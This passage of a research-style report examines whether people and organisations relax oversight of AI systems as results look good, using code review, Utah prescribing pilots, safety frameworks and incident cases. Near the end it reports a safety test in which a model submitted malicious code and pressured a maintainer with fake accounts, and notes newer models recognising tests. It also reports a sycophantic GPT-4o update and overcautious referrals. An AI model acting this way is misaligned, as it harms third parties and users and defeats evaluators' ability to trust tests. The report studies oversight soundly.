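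The person who gave an AI agent its instructions is not an independent check on its work. If a claims handler misunderstands a policy and tells the agent to apply it that way, she will probably approve the resulting letter.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of merged agent pull requests became more common over time. In mid-2025, more than half of them had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen most of the way to about 14 percent, the level for pull requests by people. But the paper also cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they continued reviewing agents' work.

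Both findings could be true, because each reviewer may relax with experience while more careful projects start using agents, raising the overall share of work that gets reviewed. But Agarwal, Miller and colleagues warn that their results depend on definitions. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if the developer who called on the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author.

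*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on code written by people. Reviewers may have been more suspicious of the AI-generated code, or it may have needed more correction.

### Why developers say they check less

Logs do not record people's reasons. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common any habit is.

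The developers' most straightforward reason for checking less was that mistakes sometimes matter little. One was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration. Another, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line. We would expect this pattern from people who weigh the effort of checking against the harm a mistake could do, and it counts against the idea that they relax simply because the agent has been doing well.

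Other reasons involved the effort of checking. Agents produce a lot of code, which developers find harder to read than their own. When developers ask for a correction, they feel they have to review everything again because the agent may have changed something else. One developer said that examining every step was "not scalable" for someone who had to move fast.

So they took shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the result for anything odd. Some trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject, including one who released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month before. This extra trust is hard to defend as a judgment of risk, since people who do not know a subject are the least able to spot mistakes in it.

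Dhanorkar and colleagues call this "good-enough" supervision and use Simon's word, satisficing, to mean that developers settle for a satisfactory amount of checking. The oversight hypothesis is instead that people check less once the AI's *results* are satisfactory. Treating a passed test as proof comes closest to that, but the interviews do not show that anyone's standard rose or fell with the agent's past performance.

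The interviews also raise a problem for Anthropic's account of experienced users, because the developers interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long. In Anthropic's data, 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can notice some of these problems without reading anything. The developers usually gave agents small tasks that they finished quickly, but agents have since taken on longer ones, so habits may have changed.

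### A right answer by the wrong method

Samir Passi, who took part in the interview study, also did fieldwork with Ranjit Singh for the research institute Data & Society. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies.

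The agent's figures fell within the range the laboratory had set as acceptable, but when the researchers went through its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent would have passed if the researchers had checked only the result.

An insurer's AI system might misread two clauses and still approve the right payment because the errors cancel out. The insurer would record a success, even though the same method could fail badly on the next claim. Performance figures cannot show this kind of near miss.

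Checking the method as well as the answer takes much longer, though. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents working together answered a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Passi and Singh share the worry that reliable AI makes people complacent, but their fieldwork does not measure this. The laboratory's staff were there to find agents' mistakes, so they had more reason to look for them than most workers do.

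### Stopping at exactly 200

The clearest evidence that people at work stop at a target comes from a Chinese medical-device company that wanted its employees to use AI more. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on the text and time of every query that about 5,000 employees sent to the company's AI assistant. From the end of March 2025, the company required employees to send 200 queries a month. It warned them the first time they fell short and fined them for repeated shortfalls.

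Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12 percent of monthly query totals were exactly 200, and 95 percent were 220 or lower. Employees rushed to send queries in the last days of the month. About 31 percent of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

In July, headquarters halved the target to 100, and 11 percent of the totals were then exactly 100. Nineteen branches switched immediately, others switched later, and 15 kept the old target for the rest of the year, so the researchers could compare employees who faced different targets in the same month. The lower target cut queries by about 29 per person a month, and about 90 percent of the lost queries were repeats or off-task. Sales staff, the only employees whose output the researchers could measure, sold 7 percent more.

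People who stop at exactly 200 are responding to the target rather than to the value of the next query. They may be satisficing, but someone who carefully weighs costs would also stop at 200 if they would be fined for doing fewer and gain nothing by doing more. A small cluster near 200 remained even after the target dropped to 100. Gong and colleagues suggest that people may have kept using the old number as a benchmark, which would be closer to an aspiration level because no fine depended on it any longer.

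The target also concerned how much people used AI, not how closely they checked it or how accurate it was. The nearest equivalent for oversight would be a quota of drafts to review. If the insurer required each handler to review 200 drafts a month, it should expect many handlers to stop at exactly 200 and to skim drafts on the last afternoon of the month to reach the quota.

### What a firm would have to log

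In these sources, people change how they check AI as they gain experience, but they don't always check less. None of the sources records what level of performance people considered good enough, so it's unclear from them whether people relaxed once they reached it. A firm could find out by recording both that level and how people check AI.

| What to log | How the insurer could do it | Why it matters |
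|---|---|---|
| The aspiration level | Each month, before results arrive, managers write down the accuracy they would call a success, and which past results or competitors they have in mind | Nobody can choose a flattering standard afterwards |
| Accuracy | Independent readers check a random sample of the same size every month | The estimate does not depend on how much the handlers read |
| Planned checking | The system stores the share of drafts due for review, who set it, when and why | This separates a manager's decision from a default setting |
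| Actual checking | The insurer plants mistakes and records how many each handler catches | A click on "approve" does not prove that anyone read the draft |
| Stakes and workload | Each record includes the size of the claim, the cost of reading and the queue of unread drafts | Less reading may be justified, or may come from pressure for speed |
| Changes and near misses | The log gives the date of every new version and staff change, and says what prevented harm in each near miss | Researchers can follow the same people before and after an event |

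The monthly sample has to be fairly large. With 2,000 drafts and accuracy near 98 percent, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. With a smaller sample, a manager could easily conclude that the system meets their standard when it doesn't, or the reverse.

The insurer could not tell from records alone whether the standard caused the change in checking. It could find out by copying the uneven rollout at the medical-device company. Suppose it has 20 regional offices that all use the same AI system, which is right 98 percent of the time. Head office raises the accuracy it calls acceptable from 97 to 99 percent in ten offices and leaves the other ten for later. Each office decides how much of the AI's work to read. Head office gives every office the same information about errors and costs, and attaches no bonus or penalty to the target, because the test would otherwise mostly measure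 incentives.

Then a new version raises accuracy to 99.5 percent everywhere. Under the earlier assumptions, reading drafts costs more than it saves when fewer than 1 percent are wrong, so managers who weigh costs should cut back by about the same amount in all 20 offices. Managers who judge by the target should cut back more in the ten offices where the system used to miss the target and now meets it. In the other ten, the system already met the target, so these managers may have stopped reading most drafts long before.

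## Case reports: staged review, AI failures and new controls

The insurer's managers could decide now, in writing, how well the AI system must perform before handlers read fewer drafts. Few organizations publish such standards. Utah has done part of this by letting companies run AI systems that its professional licensing rules might otherwise forbid, provided they agree to an oversight plan. The state's AI office must work with the agency that regulates the industry to grant this permission, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

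### Doctronic's three phases

Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. Patients prove who they are, photograph the pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects and other medicines. The system then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called this the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions.

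Published accounts differ on how long doctors will review every renewal. Fortune (2026) reported that they would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and then 10 percent of cases. Under the signed contract, which the state published as the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients in total before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after the system issues it. They then review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

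The two versions require very different amounts of checking. The contract lists 192 medicines in nine classes, so 250 per class would mean checking 2,250 renewals in advance. A total of 250 patients, with one renewal each and spread evenly across the classes, would give about 28 renewals per class. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 28 renewals rules out only error rates above roughly 10 percent. One class contains blood thinners and another vitamins. Someone who weighed the harm a mistake could cause would want to check the blood thinners for longer, but the review plan treats every listed medicine alike.

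Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives another account of the second phase, in which the company samples 10 percent of cases. If 1 percent of renewals are wrong, reviewing all of 1,000 renewals would find about 10 mistakes, while reviewing a 10 percent sample would find about one and could easily find none. A letter from the state supports the contract's version, in which a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it.

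Doctronic wrote the review plan as part of its application, and the state made it part of the contract. The director of the AI office can approve changes in writing after consulting the licensing division. The plan sets the number of patients after which doctors may check less, but not how well the system must perform first. It names measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, without giving a pass mark for any of them. In April 2026 the state told its medical licensing board that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in the first phase before the second begins, but its letter did not define the phrase (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

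The plan also has no rule for restoring fuller review. Under Dodge's plan for factories, one defect restores full inspection, whereas in Utah the state would have to change or cancel the pilot, which it can do at any time. The first phase measures approvals, agreement with doctors and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The third phase, when review is lightest, adds measures of customer satisfaction and speed, goals that could create pressure for less review.

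### Is 91 percent a pass?

In its application, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2 percent of cases. That figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, and the company's two co-founders were among its authors. The study did not test renewals. In the same visits, the system's top diagnosis matched the doctor's only 81 percent of the time.

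Figures were lower in the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal for 72 percent of requests, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as lab results. After a second doctor reviewed these cases, at least one of the two doctors was satisfied with 97 percent of the recommended renewals. The system passed the remaining 28 percent of requests to a doctor. Doctors considered 69 percent of these referrals correct and 31 percent overly cautious.

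| Measure | Result (%) |
|---|---|
| Urgent-care study: treatment plans that matched the doctor's | 99.2 |
| Urgent-care study: top diagnoses that matched the doctor's | 81 |
| Recommended renewals: first doctor agreed | 91 |
| Recommended renewals: first or second doctor agreed | 97 |
| Cases passed to a doctor: doctor agreed with passing them on | 69 |
| All requests: first doctor agreed with the system's decision | 85 |
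| All requests: as above, counting the second doctor on renewals | 89 |

The last two rows combine the others. The first of these is 0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69, or about 0.85. If the state had decided that 95 percent agreement was good enough, the system would, with the same patients, have passed on one of the pilot's five measures and failed on the other four.

The 97 percent figure is generous because the second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise it. If the second doctor had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 9 percent of them, both doctors would have approved about 83 percent of the recommended renewals. The 91 percent figure, however, is probably too harsh as a measure of safety, because the second doctor sided with the system in most of the questioned cases, and asking for a lab result is not the same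 as finding a mistake. It is also imprecise, since even if it came from 250 recommended renewals, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points.

Overall agreement has a different weakness. If Doctronic adjusted the system to approve every request on which doctors had found it too cautious, overall agreement would rise from 85 to about 94 percent, but the change would not prevent any doubtful approvals. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state's AI office welcomed caution in a new system and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. Any such change would also weaken the evidence gathered so far, because the first patients' results came from a more cautious system.

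The pilot looked even better when measured by injuries. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and the doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. But a doctor was approving every renewal, so few of the system's mistakes could have reached a patient. The lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence about what would happen without the doctor. An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses that comparing it with doctors on honest patients would not reveal.

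Doctronic's own doctors made the judgments behind the five-month figures, and the company benefits when agreement is high. The research on self-enhancement is a good reason to want other judges. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted in March that nobody was planning an independent evaluation, but the state has since started one.

### Seven months in the first phase

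The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing all of Doctronic's refill orders and that the company expected to fully automate refills soon. Fierce Healthcare also reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began.

The state may have held the company back because 91 percent agreement was not good enough. But the first phase also lasts until 250 patients have used the system, and the five-month sample was small, so the pilot may have had too few patients. Deciding between these explanations would require the number of patients at each date and the level of agreement that officials privately considered sufficient. The founders hoped the pilot would grow to tens of thousands of patients a year. With 20,000 patients, the early phases, in which doctors check every renewal, would cover only about 6 percent of them.

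Doctors outside the program objected to where it was heading. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for its immediate suspension. Alan Smith, who heads the board, told the Inquirer that members had learned of the pilot from the news. The state refused to suspend it because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That review dealt with the current risk, but the board was worried about a later stage, when the system would authorize refills by itself. The state was therefore using full review as a reason to continue a program that was moving toward less review.

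The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board formally adopted its letter in May and voted for a joint meeting with the AI office. The board and the office have since set up a working group. These changes, like the independent evaluation, followed criticism rather than an injury or a missed standard. A theory in which organizations look for problems only when their own results are poor would not have predicted them.

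### Legion's pass marks and Nolla's first hundred patients

Utah's agreement with another company, Legion, sets pass marks for Legion's AI system, which renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. A doctor reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription is issued, and the system passes only if doctors agree with it more than 98 percent of the time. For the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors review cases afterwards and the pass mark rises to more than 99 percent. After that, a random sample of cases is reviewed each month.

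Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250 requests and still pass. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91 and 97 percent would mean about 22 disagreements and seven or eight, respectively, so it would fail on either measure if Utah counted agreement in the same way. However, Legion covers a much narrower range of medicines, and its test may be easier to pass.

Chance strongly affects whether a system passes the first mark. A system that doctors would agree with 97 percent of the time in the long run would have about a 13 percent chance of passing, while one at 99 percent would have about an 11 percent chance of failing. The second mark separates good systems from mediocre ones much better because it covers four times as many requests. A system at 98 percent would pass it only about once in 200 tries.

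Legion also raises its standard as review moves later. This makes sense because a doctor who reads a renewal afterwards may be too late to stop the patient from taking the medicine. A manager who relaxes oversight because results are satisfactory would have no reason to raise the standard.

Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in October 2026 with an AI system that prescribes new treatments for mild to moderate acne. The system examines photographs of the patient's face and can prescribe only topical treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that doctors review each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy for the first 100 patients, and afterwards for roughly the next 500. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, also describes three stages, but says the second ends at the 500th patient, which would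 make it about 100 patients shorter.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI system does | Renews medicines for many long-term conditions | Renews psychiatric medicines | Prescribes new acne treatments |
| Doctors review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 to 500 patients |
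| Later review | 5 to 10 percent a month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |
| Agreement required | No figure in the plan | Over 98, then over 99 percent | No figure reported |

A first stage without a mistake would, like the insurer's 100 clean drafts, rule out only error rates above about 3 percent. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases and that the pilot was "just a chance to do it live." The people running the first stage may treat it as a formality if they already believe that the system works.

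Nolla also has good reasons for a shorter first stage. A poor acne cream usually does less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, so fewer checks may be enough. However, a new prescription requires the system to judge a condition that no doctor has examined. Nolla's patients also report their progress every week, so the company can learn that treatments are failing even after its doctors have stopped reading most prescriptions. The insurer has no comparable reports, because a customer who receives a wrong letter may not know that it is wrong.

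Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, said that members of the medical board helped develop Nolla's pilot.

In all three pilots, checking is due to drop suddenly after a set number of patients or requests, which the companies and the state chose before they had any results. Satisficing would be more likely to show up in the decision that the results so far are good enough to go ahead. As with Dodge's plan, the drop alone is not a sign of it. Officials have a great deal of discretion in that decision under Doctronic's agreement but little under Legion's.

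### Safeguards that depend on competitors

A company can also tie its standard to what other companies do. The largest AI developers publish *safety frameworks*, policies that set out which protections a model needs once it can do certain dangerous things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Some of these policies have allowed the developer to lower its protections because of a competitor.

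OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Similarly, a footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer was going ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

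These provisions resemble social aspirations, but they can also follow from weighing risks. Suppose one developer's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get dangerous help. A competitor then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60. People who can't get help from the first model can use the second, so the first developer's strictness now prevents less harm. It still has the same drawbacks, such as the model refusing harmless requests by mistake.

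It is unclear where this stops. The first developer could go down to 61 and still be more protective than its competitor. If a third company then released a model that stopped 40, the others could go down again, and the least careful developer would in effect set the minimum for the rest. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but a company has to apply it to itself while losing customers to a competitor with fewer restrictions. Several companies might each correctly decide that their own change added little risk, even if the combined increase was large.

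The capabilities of the competitor's model would help distinguish the two motives. If a competitor releases a weak model with poor safeguards, a developer that weighs risk has no reason to relax oversight, because that model gives nobody new dangerous help. One that wants only to do better than its peers might relax oversight anyway. OpenAI's provision calls for a public announcement, so any use of it should leave a dated record that researchers could compare with the competitor's release.

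These safeguards are mostly built into the product, while the oversight in this report's other cases depends on people who read or approve the AI's work. A developer could loosen one kind of control without changing the other.

### A launch that testers had doubts about

An organization can also go ahead with an AI system despite its reviewers' doubts because another measure looks good. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

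OpenAI published a detailed explanation on May 2. The update had done well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch tests didn't measure sycophancy, so there was no score to support their concern against the good results. The company released the update anyway and later described this as the wrong call.

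The favorable results were also less independent than they looked. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional training signal, and it then relied partly on users' reactions to decide whether the update was good. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this preference could both shape the model and improve its test results. The insurer would have the same problem if it trained its system on letters that customers had rated highly and then judged the system by customer satisfaction, because a letter that wrongly approved a claim would score very well.

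To judge whether OpenAI's decision was careless, we would need to know how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier versions and how those versions had turned out. If testers have vague doubts about half of all updates, and nearly all of those updates turn out fine, a company cannot stop for every doubt.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that behavioral problems such as deception or unreliability would be reasons to block a model's launch, even when its scores were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and let some users try models early. Of the three meanings of a reset, these changes come closest to a new order of priority among goals. The sycophancy tests could eventually provide a numerical standard too, if OpenAI decided how much sycophancy was too much.

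### Two accounts of a rule at Amazon

Outsiders sometimes cannot even tell whether a company introduced a new control. In March 2026, after a series of outages at Amazon, the Financial Times reported that the company would require senior engineers to sign off on colleagues' AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing such a rule.

If the newspaper was right, the outages led Amazon to bring back a human check on work it had been letting through with less scrutiny. Amazon denies that this check ever existed, and if that is true, the case is no evidence of a reset. When a manager asks in a meeting for more care, one person might hear a new rule and another a reminder. The settings of the company's code review system before and after the outages would show whether engineers could still release such changes without a senior colleague's approval.

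Even that would not show what level of reliability Amazon considered good enough. A company that had tolerated several small outages might act after a large one because its standard had changed or because customers had noticed.

A rule like this would also be hard to maintain. Suppose ten engineers each make 12 changes a day with AI, and one senior engineer can read 40 a day properly. Two thirds of the changes would have to wait, or the senior engineer would have to approve most of them after only a glance.

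### A near miss during a safety test

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous behavior. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

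Testing a model with its safeguards off can be reasonable, since the purpose is to find out what the model can do without them. But it makes the remaining barriers between the model and the outside world more important, and in this test the model could reach real people.

The institute tried to explain the incident, even though its record would have stayed perfect if it had judged its tests only by the harm they caused. In October 2026, it reported that it had replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

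In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognizing the scenario, and they might behave differently in ordinary use. A low attack rate in the replays does not prove to managers that the problem is over and that they can relax controls again.

An organization can investigate a near miss without adding a lasting control, such as a rule that tests run with safeguards off may not reach real websites.

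### Why these cases cannot show how common the pattern is

None of these accounts of failures describes anyone later loosening a new control, but most appeared too early to do so. OpenAI announced its new launch rules within a week of withdrawing the update, and the dispute over Amazon's rule took place in the same month as the outages. The UK institute reported on its incident about three months afterwards. Researchers needed years of records to see attention to safety rise and fall at the drug makers. Someone could check OpenAI's promise by listing every later launch that testers objected to and counting how often the objection stopped it.

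These cases also became known because they were dramatic, disputed or both. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI systems with good results, and 300 of them relax oversight. Suppose also that 5 percent of those 300 firms (15) have a public failure, as do 1 percent of the other 700 (7). A journalist who studied only these 22 firms would find that about two thirds had relaxed oversight, compared with 30 percent of all the firms. The journalist would miss the 285 firms that relaxed oversight without a public failure, some of which were probably right to do so.

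The failures would seem to show that relaxing oversight is harmful even if oversight had no effect. If 2 percent of each group failed, 6 of the firms that had relaxed oversight would be in the news, each with a manager who had recently said that the system was doing well. Utah's pilots could provide a fairer sample if the state published the same figures for every company it admits, including those that get no news coverage. The figures would need to include the date each company moved to lighter review and the results available to officials at the time.
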